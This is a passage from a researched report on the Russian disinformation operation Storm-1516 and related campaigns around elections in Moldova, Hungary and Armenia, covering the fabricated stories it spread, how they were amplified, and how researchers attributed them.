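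EU Files published about 200 articles in under a week. The researchers ran ten of them through two AI detectors, which classified all ten as probably machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but the researchers also read all 200 articles and found only one that was original, the one Gugger had shared. The articles carried the names of people at Digi24, a Romanian news outlet. The site kept publishing for a day after the corruption story came out, then stopped.

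The researchers next listed the accounts that had reposted the story and searched for other stories those accounts had shared about Moldova between 19 June and 25 September. They found 17, and attributed 12 to Storm-1516 and 5 to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose articles appeared on its own website and on a few sites that regularly republish them.

Tracing stories through shared distributors nearly led to a false attribution. An anonymous portal called REST Media used Storm-1516's distributors for months, so gnidaproject at first suspected John Mark Dougan, who runs CopyCop. Later evidence pointed to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media project, and to a Serbian blogger, who then acknowledged her role. Nazari and colleagues have a stronger case for stories that appeared on fake news sites than for those that circulated only as videos, because the sites followed the same pattern as EU Files.

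The boundary between Storm-1516 and the Foundation is also uncertain. On 30 May the Foundation published an invented investigation that accused Sandu of involvement in child trafficking. A researcher from the Gnida Project warned that its appearance on the Foundation's site did not prove Storm-1516 had made the story, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-backed Matryoshka bots and Prigozhin-linked site target Moldova’s Maia Sandu*.

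### Fabrications about Sandu and PAS

At least one Storm-1516 story predates the period Nazari and colleagues searched. An article dated 22 May on a fake site called "The EU Insider" falsely claimed that Ion Ceban, the mayor of the capital, Chișinău, had accused Sandu of embezzling American aid money. It carried the byline of Radu Dumitrescu, a real journalist at the English-language outlet Romania Insider, according to The Insider's *Russian propaganda group Storm-1516 is using identities of real journalists*. Daly gives the invented sum as $2.6 million and suggests that the operators chose Dumitrescu because he had often exposed Russian operations. The operators began stealing journalists' names in France at about the same time.

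Using Ceban made the story more believable, because a reader who looked him up would have found a real mayor. The fake site's name was also close to that of Dumitrescu's real employer. But both men were easy to reach, so a journalist could have disproved the story with a phone call.

The second story was cruder and spread more widely. On 28 July someone registered a domain for an imitation of the celebrity magazine *OK!*'s website. On 30 July the site published a false story that Sandu, who is unmarried and has no children, had bought sperm from gay celebrities. It too carried a real reporter's name. Rusu (2025), in *A Massive and Ruthless Disinformation Campaign Targets Maia Sandu*, put the time of publication at 11.51 UTC and counted more than 25 Telegram and X accounts that had spread the story by 4 August. Posts by two influential accounts drew nearly two million views between them. Reset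 Tech, a non-profit that monitors Russian influence operations, described the story as an attempt to discredit Sandu by "weaponising gender stereotypes", according to Vakulina (2025), in *Oh it's personal*.

From mid-August the operators also tried to discredit the vote. In a video posted on 18 August, a supposed election worker in Chișinău showed ballots already marked for PAS and said she was acting on orders from the government and Sandu. Jones (2025), in *Online disinformation intensifies ahead of Moldovan parliamentary elections*, described the video as AI-generated, while Nazari and colleagues thought it was either manipulated or staged.

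The table shows where five of the stories appeared and gives Nazari and colleagues' figures for how far four of them spread. All five stories are false.

| Start | Claim | Where it appeared | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | PAS sold off the country's electricity for a donation | EU Files | At least 30 X accounts within hours |
| 18 August | Ballots already marked for PAS | Video on X | At least 19 accounts, several million views |
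| 29 August | Sandu sent criminals to Ukraine as executioners | The Foundation's site and VT Foreign Policy | At least 30 channels, over 4 million views |
| 18 September | PAS promised higher taxes and conscription for women | A copy of the party's campaign site | At least 14 accounts, several hundred thousand views |
| 23 September | Sandu agreed to take France's chemical waste | GB Reporter, a fake British news site | No separate figure |

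Bloomberg found another post, with at least 2.3 million views, that told a fabricated story about Sandu. It was still on X without a warning label in June 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week, which does not say what the story was. This was probably not the ballot video post that had 2.4 million views by September 2025, since view counts don't normally fall.

### Fan accounts and 45 million views

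Nazari and colleagues list 40 accounts that repeatedly shared the stories. Some belong to known people, such as Chay Bowes, an Irish journalist who works for RT. Many others pose as news services and, like CopyCop's sites, post the fabrications among mostly real news.

The oddest were the fan accounts, three devoted to Donald Trump or his daughter Ivanka, two to football and one to Jeffrey Epstein. They were labelled as fan or parody accounts, so they didn't claim to be the celebrities. But they hid their purpose, since people who follow an account for news of Ivanka Trump don't expect it to carry claims about Moldovan ballots. "IvankaNews_" published the ballot post that received 2.4 million views.

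The posts the researchers examined had about 45 million views on X. Two days before the vote, *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* (Maitland, Lee and Roache, 2025) reported a total of 17.7 million. That total covers only Storm-1516's claims, while the larger one seems to include the Foundation's too, which may explain part of the gap.

Either total is many times Moldova's population, but few viewers liked or reposted what they saw. The ballot video had several million views, about 10,000 likes and a few hundred reposts. Spam accounts also appear to have boosted at least two posts, one of which received 266 quote posts. The Foundation's story about executioners consistently got more reposts than Storm-1516's material, though still not many.

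The claims also reached AI chatbots. When Maitland and colleagues asked the largest chatbots about the false stories, more than a third of the answers were inaccurate. Moldovans who never used X could have come across a story through a chatbot, though nobody has measured how many did.

### Why tell Americans about Moldova?

Most of this material was in English, which few Moldovans use for their news. The woman in the ballot video spoke Romanian, but the subtitles and the posts were in English. Of the 40 accounts that Nazari and colleagues list, 30 posted in English, five in Russian and none in Romanian, the country's main language. Rusu concluded from the accounts and sites behind the *OK!* story that its audience, at least at that stage, was outside Moldova.

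One likely purpose was to weaken foreign support for Moldova's government. Nazari and colleagues think the operators were addressing the Western far right, especially Trump's supporters, and they compare the campaign with Russia's long effort to make Ukraine's government look corrupt to the countries that help it. Moldova's government analysts similarly believe the aim is to make European leaders less willing to support Chișinău, according to Moldpres' *CCSCD report*.

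The stories could also return to Moldova as apparent news from abroad. The Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation considers this the main use of X in the campaign. Operators make foreigners appear to agree on something, and local actors then cite this apparent agreement as outside confirmation.

On 22 September, Storm-1516's operators began spreading a false claim that Moldovans voting by post from the United States had received ballots that left out two opposition parties, much like the forged Leipzig ballots without the AfD. By the next day, a Telegram channel presented as Moldovan was repeating the claim. The channel cited two Romanian-language news sites and an account called "Dangerous Thoughts", which made one fabrication look like three separate reports.

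Those two sites led the centre to a network of 258 domains, registered in July and August, whose sites published only in Romanian. It attributed them to CopyCop because they had its usual AI-rewritten articles and used some of the same registrars and hosts. gnidaproject counted only 175 sites, perhaps because the centre's count included subdomains, and found that only 75 of them clearly spread Storm-1516's stories. The other 100 seem to have promoted pro-Russian outlets.

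Almost all the known views were on X, mostly on posts in English, which suggests that Moldovan citizens were not the primary audience, although Nazari and colleagues say they were. The operators did prepare for readers in Moldova and Romania, but nobody has published visitor numbers for the Romanian sites. A site with few visitors can still give a Telegram channel a source to cite, but that makes the site's influence on voters harder to trace.

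### Responses before the vote

The centre discovered the Romanian-language network on 23 September, five days before the election, and says it neutralised it with foreign partners. The timing fits gnidaproject's observation that most of the sites went down in the last days before the vote. By then the operators had been able to use them for at least a month.

Appeals to hosting companies achieved less. EU Files, GB Reporter and the copy of the PAS site were all registered through Hostinger, the Lithuanian company that had told CORRECTIV in January it was investigating the German sites. When Nazari and colleagues asked Hostinger for help, it acknowledged their email but did not engage further. The copies of *OK!* and the PAS site went offline, but the researchers do not say who removed them.

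The EU sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice on 15 July. The sanctions froze its funds and, under the European Commission's guidance, also forbid others to host its material or distribute it on social media. On the same day, the Foundation began spreading two more false stories about PAS, and the one about executioners followed in August. Nazari and colleagues argue that platforms carrying material from either the Foundation or Storm-1516 were breaking the sanctions. That argument is harder to support for Storm-1516's own stories, because the July decision named only the Foundation.

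Moldova directed most of its defence at the larger Russian effort. In August its Supreme Court upheld a ban on Shor's political bloc, as Jones reported. Its security service asked for several sites to be blocked shortly before the vote, but many blocked sites soon reappeared at new addresses, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service attributes the authorities' success mainly to arrests, the closure of organisations working for Russia and the power to block illicit money.

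### The result and the sudden stop

PAS won 50.20 percent of the vote and kept its majority, so it could govern without a coalition partner. The Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation concluded that Russia had missed its immediate electoral goal, but worried about lasting damage to trust in institutions.

On 27 September, the day before the election, the operators released a staged video of "wrong" ballots burning in a bucket in the street. Three more fraud stories appeared on election day, including one about people supposedly voting several times in Verona, Italy, but gnidaproject attributes all three to Storm-1516 only with low confidence.

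The campaign almost stopped after the vote. In the following two months or so, gnidaproject found only one more Storm-1516 story about Moldova, a set of edited dashcam videos from Verona on 9 October. Matryoshka and the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind Doppelganger, also almost stopped targeting the country, while Storm-1516 continued to attack Armenia and Ukraine.

The stories may have stopped because they were meant to prepare foreign audiences for a disputed result. Several late stories would have served that purpose, such as the false report of 19 September that the government was mobilising police to crush mass protests after the vote. Such stories were of little use once PAS had a clear majority. If the operators had mainly wanted to wear down Western support or damage Sandu's reputation abroad, they would have had good reason to continue, since Moldova still needed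 that support in October and Sandu was still president.

By July 2026, Moldova's security services were warning that the Kremlin planned to interfere in the next elections and had already begun a campaign to destabilise the country, according to РБК-Україна's *Націлені на нас*.

### Why some Moldovans believe Russian stories

*The Last Mile of Russian Interference* (2026), a report by Kevin Limonier and Maxime Audinet for IRSEM, the French military's research institute, examines what Moldovans make of the Russian narratives that reach them. Limonier and Audinet did fieldwork in the summer of 2025, as Storm-1516's operators were setting up their sites, and concentrated on Gagauzia, an autonomous region in southern Moldova. They combined ethnographic research with a digital investigation to follow the narratives to the people who heard them.

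Russian media are officially banned in Moldova, but Limonier and Audinet found that people still had several ways to access them, including clandestine equipment for watching Russian television, which the researchers linked to cybercriminal networks. They found that Russian narratives succeeded in Gagauzia not only because people had access to them, but also because people felt marginalised as a region, as an ethnic and cultural group, or politically and socially. Some of that marginalisation was real and some was perceived.

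LibMod's *The Russian FIMI Playbook in Moldova* similarly argues that, across the country as a whole, Russian campaigns rarely create weaknesses and mostly exploit existing ones, such as corruption and poor public services. It also describes a divided media landscape, in which Romanian-language outlets broadly support European integration while a large Russian-language audience remains open to the Kremlin's version of events.

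Storm-1516 was poorly placed to reach that Russian-language audience because its fake local sites were in Romanian and its most-viewed posts were in English. A story about Sandu and Hollywood celebrities could get millions of views on X without addressing anything that angered people in Gagauzia. A rumour that fitted their grievances might have mattered even if only a few hundred people heard it. Limonier and Audinet therefore argue against treating foreign interference purely as a security problem. Taking down the Romanian-language sites removed one source of false stories but did nothing about the sense of neglect that made some Moldovans willing to believe them.

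## Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026

Before 2026, Storm-1516's election campaigns had mostly targeted governments that supported Ukraine, but in Hungary its operators worked in favour of the government. Viktor Orbán, prime minister for 16 years, had close ties to the Kremlin and used Hungary's veto to block EU decisions on aid to Ukraine. His main opponent in the election of 12 April was Péter Magyar, a member of Orbán's party, Fidesz, until he criticised it in an online interview in February 2024. The interview went viral, and Magyar launched the Tisza party the next month, according to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026).

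Storm-1516 published its first known story about the election in late January 2026. Confidence that Orbán would win doesn't fully explain the late start. By June 2025, more Hungarians expected a Tisza victory than a Fidesz one, according to a poll cited by Political Capital, a Budapest research institute. That August, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, publicly claimed that the European Commission was plotting to replace Orbán with Magyar. The operators may have kept to their usual timetable, since they had also begun registering sites about three months before Germany's election.

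### From smuggled cash to an invented memoir

The first story falsely claimed that Magyar had smuggled $16.7 million from Ukraine to London for President Volodymyr Zelensky's circle. Magyar had visited Kyiv in July 2024, but to deliver aid to a children's hospital damaged by a missile. The story's source was a "European Center for Investigative Journalism", which claimed to have worked in Brussels since 2019. Its website was registered on 20 January 2026 and its articles were backdated, according to Telex's *Disinformation campaigns targeting Hungarian opposition* (2026). A second story, in early February, falsely accused Magyar of embezzling EU aid.

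Péter Buda, a former Hungarian national security officer, thought that people with a Hungarian background had written the first story, because a supposedly Belgian site cited a Hungarian-language article about the attack on Kyiv. The Gnida Project believes that Storm-1516 often hires contractors who know the region and its language. However, the next story, published on 20 February, was in such awkward Hungarian that Telex's journalists took it for a poor translation. It falsely accused Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and critic of Orbán, of abusing pupils, and mentioned three times that Magyar supported him. Iványi denied the accusation and pressed charges, according to *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures* by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz.

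The pace increased in late March. All the claims in this table are false.

| Start | Claim | Where it appeared | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi recruited Hungarians to fight for Ukraine | Hirekhub24, a fake news site | Around 100,000 Facebook users, possibly including those who saw the Iványi story |
| 23 March | Magyar insulted Donald Trump | A copy of Euronews | Thousands of views for some posts |
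| 28 March | Tisza's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, was linked to Jeffrey Epstein's crimes | 24veritas, a fake news site | No figure |
| 2 April | Magyar would stage a coup if he lost | 24veritas | Tens of thousands, together with the conscription story |
| 4 April | Magyar would bring back conscription | A copy of Tisza's campaign site | More than 20,000 Facebook users |
| 6 April | A memoir by Magyar's former wife accused him of cruelty and indecency | Magyarhirek24, a fake news site | No figure |
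| 9 April | Ukraine would seize Hungary's parliament building if Tisza lost | duna.center, a third-party site | No figure |
| 9 April | Magyar had withdrawn from the election | A copy of Sky News | No figure |

The false report on the fake Euronews site carried a real journalist's byline. It claimed that Magyar had insulted Trump at a rally and promised to undo agreements with the United States. A video with Euronews branding repeated the claim. Euronews' fact-checkers found that several accounts had posted the video in quick succession with similar captions, and X's location tool placed those accounts in the United States and Africa. The fake site soon went offline. The story could damage Magyar abroad even if no Hungarian believed it, since he would need to work with Trump if he won.

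The operators also falsely claimed that Judit Varga, Magyar's former wife, had published a memoir accusing Magyar. She had been Orbán's justice minister, which made such a book easy to imagine. Lead Stories' *NO Book By Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyar's Ex-Wife Accused Him* (2026) could not find the title at a major Hungarian bookseller, and traced the story to a site registered on 6 April, the day it published the claim. The site's contact page contained the opening words of the American television series *Law & Order*. A post on X spread the story in English on 8 April, and Varga confirmed that she had written no such book.

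Most of the attributions come from the Gnida Project, but two other groups' findings support the overall picture. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) described a coordinated campaign "aligned with the Russian Storm-1516 ecosystem", and ISD linked six new websites to the operation, including the Euronews copy. All six were registered within two weeks. The Gnida Project also noticed that most of the Hungarian videos had the same unusual vertical dimensions, much as the campaigns against Armenia had their own recognisable style.

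The evidence of Storm-1516's involvement is weaker for a few stories. gnidaproject called Storm-1516 only the "likely" source of a fabricated video from around 1 March, which showed Magyar in soiled trousers and implied that he used drugs. Lakmusz later strengthened the link to Storm-1516 by finding that the Facebook page promoting this video had also advertised the coup and conscription stories. The parliament story first appeared on a site that may have belonged to a pro-Russian Hungarian Telegram channel, so Storm-1516 might have spread a video that somebody else made.

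The Gnida Project attributed about 13 stories to the operation, two of them tentatively. Defense One (2026) reported that Clemson researchers had identified 11 stories, several of which received thousands of reposts. Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reported several dozen items about Hungary. Given the two lower counts, these were probably separate videos and posts rather than separate stories.

### English on X, Hungarian on Facebook

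In Moldova, most of the operation's known audience had been on English-language X. In Hungary, the operators typically promoted English-language sites on X to readers abroad and also bought Facebook advertisements that sent Hungarians to Hungarian-language sites. The Gnida Project called the use of different sites for the two audiences a "tactical shift".

The Iványi story spread by both routes. A page on X that mainly spread Fidesz propaganda shared the article first, but its post drew only a few hundred views. The next day, 17 Nigerian English-language channels, each with tens of thousands of followers, posted the article and a video within a few hours. The same day, a Facebook page in the fake site's name began running two advertisements. They reached 35,000 and 90,000 people, mostly over 55, in 24 hours, according to Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic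 Methodist pastor* (2026). Lakmusz put their combined reach at nearly 100,000, less than the sum of the two figures, presumably because some people saw both.

The advertisements' reach was equivalent to about 1% of Hungary's population. This was far smaller than the view counts for Moldova, but it is a better measure of exposure among voters because the advertisements were aimed at people in Hungary. They also drew a few thousand reactions and a few hundred shares from users Telex judged to be real Hungarians. The conscription advertisements mostly reached people over 50. It is unclear whether the operators targeted older users or Facebook's system showed them the advertisements because they were more likely to respond.

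Storm-1516 had rarely advertised on Facebook before, although the Internet Research Agency had. gnidaproject suggests that weaker moderation on American platforms may have encouraged the return to Facebook advertising. The operators used it again in Armenia weeks later.

### Why Meta's advertising ban did not stop them

Meta, which owns Facebook, had stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025 in response to new EU rules. The ban covers advertisements from candidates and parties and any that support or oppose an election outcome. Meta can only refuse advertisements it recognises as political, and the operators made this harder. The page behind the Iványi advertisements began as a page for a car repair shop called "Nvghsdv" and was renamed on 20 February. Most of its 4,800 followers were clearly fake. The page behind the conscription advertisements was listed as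 a beauty salon, but Paternoster (2026), in *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary’s elections*, reported that nobody could find a salon of that name in Hungary.

Hungarian parties had little need for disguise, since they got advertisements past Meta under their own names. Political Capital counted 457 political advertisements by Fidesz and two opposition parties in the first six weeks of 2026. Meta usually stopped such advertisements only after they had started running, often after hundreds of thousands of people had seen them. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), an EDMO briefing based on Lakmusz's work, reports that Meta took no action against repeat offenders, who could place the same advertisement again.

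Before the ban took effect, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Meta's and Google's platforms, 87 percent of the Hungarian total. The ban still reduced overall volume sharply enough for Political Capital to conclude that Fidesz had lost much of its advantage online. Evading the ban was much harder for a party used to buying advertisements on a huge scale than for an operation that could easily place the few it needed.

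### Other Russian operations and Fidesz's own campaign

Journalists reported several other Russian plans to help Orbán, but none is known to have been part of Storm-1516's campaign. On 6 March the investigative outlet VSquare wrote that the Kremlin had sent a three-man team linked to the GRU to Budapest. Five days later, the Financial Times reported that the Kremlin had approved a plan by the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary Votes. Moscow Decides?* describes the plan as a covert campaign of pro-Orbán memes and videos disguised as the work of ordinary Hungarians. At the end of March, gnidaproject knew of no evidence that the agency had carried it out.

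According to the Washington Post, SVR officers proposed staging an assassination attempt on Orbán to change the course of the campaign. It is unknown how far up the Russian government the proposal went. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the report as disinformation, and Orbán's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, called it a conspiracy theory, according to Telex's *'Preposterous conspiracy theories'* (2026).

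Matryoshka carried out a campaign using fake news reports in English. NewsGuard's Alice Lee told Euronews (2026) that one imitated *Le Monde* and falsely accused a Ukrainian artist of poisoning Hungarian dogs. Most of the campaign's posts on X had around 100,000 views, but the tracking group Antibot4Navalny thought the views were artificial. Lakmusz's *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated* found that the campaign had no mass audience in Hungary. Lakmusz's staff had received links to the videos by email, probably from the operators, who may have hoped that a debunking would draw more attention to the fakes.

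Another network resembled Storm-1516's distributors but had a different task, boosting Hungarian-language posts in favour of Orbán. Alliance4Europe found that it used hundreds of fake X profiles, mainly run from Nigeria and other West African countries. The organisation had first noticed them during the Dutch election of October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *NGO points out online foreign influence at elections*. Murray and colleagues found that Storm-1516 used commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. The same businesses might serve both campaigns, but a shared region does not establish that.

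Hungarian sources produced far more false material than any of these operations. Fidesz's central message was that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. In January its Budapest branch posted an AI-generated video in which a Hungarian soldier is executed while his daughter waits for him at home. The National Resistance Movement, a group allied with Fidesz, drew millions of views with its own AI videos. Two days before the vote, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* described a network of about 80 TikTok and Facebook pages that had spread the government's messages in at least 3,000 AI videos. Nobody has established who ran the network.

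The conscription story shows how hard it is to separate the influence of the Russian and domestic campaigns. In October 2025, Fidesz's youth wing circulated a clip of Ruszin-Szendi that cut the first half of a sentence, making him seem to call for mandatory military service. A government pamphlet for pensioners repeated the false quotation. When Storm-1516 attributed a similar promise to Magyar six months later, many voters had already heard the claim from their own government. Tisza's manifesto ruled out conscription. Paternoster found no evidence that Fidesz was behind the Storm-1516 version, and the operators could easily have copied a theme on display throughout the country.

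### Who responded before the vote

Officials in France, Germany and the United States publicly warned voters about Storm-1516. In Hungary, the government stood to gain from Storm-1516's stories. In February, Telex noted that the authorities were silent about Russian interference, while Orbán accused Ukraine of meddling. Szabolcs Panyi, a journalist who investigates Russian influence, told Life in War that Hungarian counterintelligence was busy watching the opposition and journalists and had no orders to counter the Russians.

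Journalists and fact-checkers worked to expose the disinformation. The Gnida Project published a special report on the campaign on 23 February, three days after the Iványi story appeared, and Lakmusz published a weekly digest of false claims. The EU helped indirectly by funding the Hungarian Digital Media Observatory, in which Lakmusz and Political Capital took part, and through the advertising rules that led Meta to ban political ads.

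TikTok said that in four months it had removed four networks that targeted Hungarian politics. It also banned accounts that NewsGuard had reported for posting AI-made attacks on Magyar, but those belonged to a different covert operation. The Facebook page that advertised the coup and conscription stories was gone by 10 April, but its advertisements had already reached tens of thousands of people.

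Magyar defended himself by warning supporters that smears were coming. Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, argue that voters therefore saw the attacks as something they had been told to expect rather than as revelations. The warnings would have helped against both Russian fabrications and Fidesz's claims, and Magyar didn't need to know who had made a story to warn people about it.

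### What Orbán's defeat can and cannot show

Tisza won 55.8 percent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. Fidesz and its ally won 36.3 percent and 52 seats. gnidaproject observed no Storm-1516 stories about Hungary on election day or after Tisza's victory. As in Moldova, some of the late stories would have been useful if the result had been disputed. The stories about a coup by Magyar and the seizure of parliament could have made protests against a Tisza defeat look like part of a violent plot.

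Storm-1516, the other Russian operations and Fidesz's much larger campaign together failed to keep Orbán in power. His defeat doesn't show whether the fabrications had any effect, because nobody knows how Hungarians would have voted without them. A poll that the BBC reported on 1 April, before the operators published five more stories, had Tisza at 58 percent and Fidesz at 35. The result differed from the poll by about two points for Tisza and one for Fidesz. Differences that small could easily be polling error, so by this rough check the five stories had at most a small net effect on the national vote.

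Political Capital's explanation for the result focuses mostly on Fidesz. Its researchers argue that propaganda could no longer outweigh people's daily experiences, such as falling living standards and poor public services, once a credible challenger was talking about them. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, despite the government's warnings. Most Hungarians (62 percent) rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 78 percent of government supporters accepted it. These figures suggest that the government kept loyal voters with this message but did not win new ones. They do not separate the effect of Magyar's warnings from that of prices or hospitals, or measure belief in any of Storm-1516's stories.

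Russian help may have reduced Orbán's vote. Reports of Moscow's plans and of his government's contacts with Russian leaders allowed Tisza to present Orbán's Russia policy as a threat to Hungarian sovereignty, which he claimed to defend. Political Capital considers this one reason for his defeat. If it is right, the exposure of Russian operations may have influenced more voters than the operations did. Storm-1516 probably contributed little to that reaction compared with the reports about spies and a staged assassination.

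Fact-checkers writing for Tech Policy Press warned against judging disinformation, or the work of countering it, by who wins an election. Before the vote, Botond Feledy, a foreign policy expert quoted in EDMO's briefing, said people overestimated what Russian falsehoods could do on a single election day and underestimated how years of them divide a society. Orbán's landslide defeat is not evidence against that slower effect.

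The result also provides little evidence of how the English-language stories affected the foreign readers they were meant for. On 14 April, two days after the election, Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's main opposition party and an ally of Orbán, suggested that Magyar had killed a puppy, a claim from the invented memoir. According to Notes from Poland (2026), his party's spokesman admitted about four hours later that the claim was untrue, but said that Kaczyński had relied on information the media had been circulating for days.

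## Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026

Storm-1516 had been attacking Armenia's prime minister for more than a year when the country voted on 7 June 2026, eight weeks after Hungary. Armenia belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and a Russian-led trade bloc. Its relations with Moscow worsened after it lost Nagorno-Karabakh, a region with a mostly Armenian population, to Azerbaijan between 2020 and 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians fled, and Taipei Times' *Russian disinformation targets Armenian election* (2026) describes Armenians' frustration over Russia's perceived failure to protect their country.

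Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan responded by moving closer to the West. In spring 2025 parliament passed a law to start the process of joining the EU, and that August Armenia signed a peace deal with Azerbaijan. *Noise without effect* (Marinier and Châtelet, 2026), a report for the research group CheckFirst, describes how Russian officials argued that Armenia could not pursue EU membership and stay in the trade bloc, and how Vladimir Putin suggested that it risked a "Ukraine scenario". For Moscow, the election was a chance to stop Armenia's turn towards Europe. One of Pashinyan's main opponents, former president Robert Kocharyan, campaigned with the slogan "Less Russia means more Turkey".

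Storm-1516's first story about Armenia, in April 2025, was a video in which a supposedly underage girl falsely accused Pashinyan of rape. On 30 May, several outlets published a false report that he had bought a €3.1 million villa near Marseille with misappropriated French aid, according to The New Arab's *Pro-Russia network targets Armenian PM with disinfo campaign* (2025). The operators then exploited a dispute between the government and the Armenian Apostolic Church. As Armenia's relations with Turkey and Azerbaijan improved, the operators began claiming that Pashinyan was selling the country to both.

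gnidaproject regards the stories of spring 2025 as preparation for the election. They could also have been a reaction to the EU law passed at about that time, since Storm-1516 attacks some governments when no vote is near. The Armenian-language websites are clearer evidence of planning. The operators had dozens of them by the end of 2025, about six months before the vote.

### A prison cook, an affair and a false priest

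On 9 October 2025, two months after the peace deal, the operators released a video of a staged interrogation of a supposed cook at an Azerbaijani prison. In the invented story, someone had paid the cook to poison Vicken Euljekjian, an Armenian held there. The video imitated footage from Azerbaijan's state security service, and the operators had also set up an X account in the service's name. An article on a fake news site, Armenian Insider, linked to that account as its source. X later suspended the account.

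In February 2026 the operators falsely claimed that Pashinyan's wife, Anna Hakobyan, was having an affair with a Turkish actor. The actor's nationality connected the smear to the claim that Pashinyan was giving the country away to Turkey. The story appeared on Velvet News, a fake site with a British web address. Okay Deprem, a Turkish propagandist who spends much of his time in Russian-occupied Ukraine, repeated it on the Turkish news site OdaTV. Deprem wrote many of the articles about Armenia that Storm-1516's accounts cited. *L'Armenia è diventata il banco di prova delle campagne di influenza russe* (Carrer, 2026) reports that NewsGuard considers him one of the campaign's main channels.

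The false priest, "Gevorg Khachatryan", appeared in an invented investigation by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which claimed that Pashinyan was planning to kill the head of the Armenian Church. In a video, Khachatryan said the authorities had kidnapped and tortured him. CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, concluded that somebody had used AI to alter his face.

gnidaproject compared the priest's face with that of "Aziz Yerganian", a fictitious journalist from a Storm-1516 campaign whose articles appeared in Turkish outlets, and a face-recognition tool rated the two as practically identical. The match suggests that the Foundation and Storm-1516 share production materials as well as distributors. It isn't conclusive, because whoever made the priest's video could have copied Yerganian's published portrait.

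### How 45 campaigns spread on X

DFRLab published the most detailed study of the Armenian campaigns on 29 July 2026, together with CivilNet, whose logo the operators had forged for some of their videos. The researchers collected more than 1,650 original posts on X from June 2025 to June 2026. They linked two accounts if both had posted about the same fabricated story, then looked for accounts that appeared together in at least five of the 45 campaigns. They found a closely connected group of accounts, many of which had also taken part in campaigns around other elections. At least seven accounts in the data belonged to the network of marketing accounts that Clemson's researchers had found spreading stories about Hungary.

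To see whether the accounts were sharing a script, the researchers measured how similar their posts were. They gave each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, a weight:

weight = frequency in the post × log(total posts ÷ posts containing the term)

DFRLab compared each pair of posts about the same story, giving a low weight to words that nearly everyone uses, such as "Armenia", and a high weight to unusual phrases. It scored each pair from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (identical) and treated any score above 0.75 as a sign of coordination. Six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns.

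People who write about the same event use many of the same words, so a high similarity score alone does not prove coordination. DFRLab also had to translate 56 of the 529 messages it compared, and translation software tends to make different phrasings more alike. The repetition across eight stories is more convincing than any single score, because unconnected users are unlikely to describe that many stories in similar words.

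The most active account, DangerousThinkg, took part in 26 of the campaigns. It has averaged more than 325 posts a day since May 2023, and nearly 94 percent of the 2026 posts that DFRLab checked were reposts. DFRLab has moderate confidence that some accounts received money. Its newest evidence is an unconfirmed screenshot of an offer to pay a French user €100 to post a video about Pashinyan.

For a sample of 15 campaigns, DFRLab counted 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, such as likes and reposts, or about one for every 850 views. The most-viewed stories did not draw the most interactions per post. A false claim that Pashinyan had agreed to hand part of the southern province of Syunik to Azerbaijan had 24.1 million views and averaged 434 interactions per post. A story about his wife and a Muslim man, apparently the one about the actor, had about 7 million views but averaged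 751 interactions per post.

The G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, through which member governments share information about foreign interference, reached a higher total. It identified 17 incidents between January and June 2026 that were probably Storm-1516's work and that drew more than 200 million views on X, according to PAN.am's *G7 report identifies foreign interference targeting Armenia’s elections*. That is about 80 views for each of the 2.5 million registered voters reported in the international observers' *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (ODIHR, 2026). The G7 governments could not tell how many of the views were genuine, and thought it unlikely that the stories had reached a broad audience in Armenia.

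### What the websites had in common

DFRLab also tested whether the same people had built the websites that carried the stories. The researchers ranked the features the sites shared by how unlikely they were to be coincidental. They treated a shared tracking code, author account or email address as strong evidence, and a shared server address, page structure or image as supporting evidence. Using the same popular hosting company or common software could strengthen the case for a link but was not enough on its own to establish one.

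The researchers first compared twelve English- and French-language sites that posed as news outlets in several countries. No two shared a tracking code, server address or security certificate, the technical traces that usually link such sites. But ten had other features in common, especially in how their pages were built. The researchers scored the similarity of the pages' underlying code on a scale from 0 to 100, on which unrelated sites usually score below 50. Armenia Daily scored 86.2 with another fake Armenian site, Daily Armenia, and 88.3 with Toronto Journal, a site from a campaign against a different country.

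Most of the sites used the same commercial design, Fox, which would raise the scores even if unrelated people had bought it. The case is therefore strongest for pairs of sites with something else in common. Armenia Daily and Daily Armenia shared a registered author, and both relaunched in October 2025. Their web addresses had once belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel company. DFRLab suspects that the operators wanted old addresses because search engines tend to rank them higher than new ones.

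Articles on three of the sites contained Russian words in otherwise fluent Armenian sentences, sometimes as Russian stems with correct Armenian endings. DFRLab concluded that the operators probably speak Russian and rely on automated translation. One article also contained fragments of English and Chinese, so a foreign word may only be a software error. The Russian words are better evidence because they recur, often in phrases that introduce quotations, and DFRLab found nothing similar on the mainstream Armenian outlets it checked.

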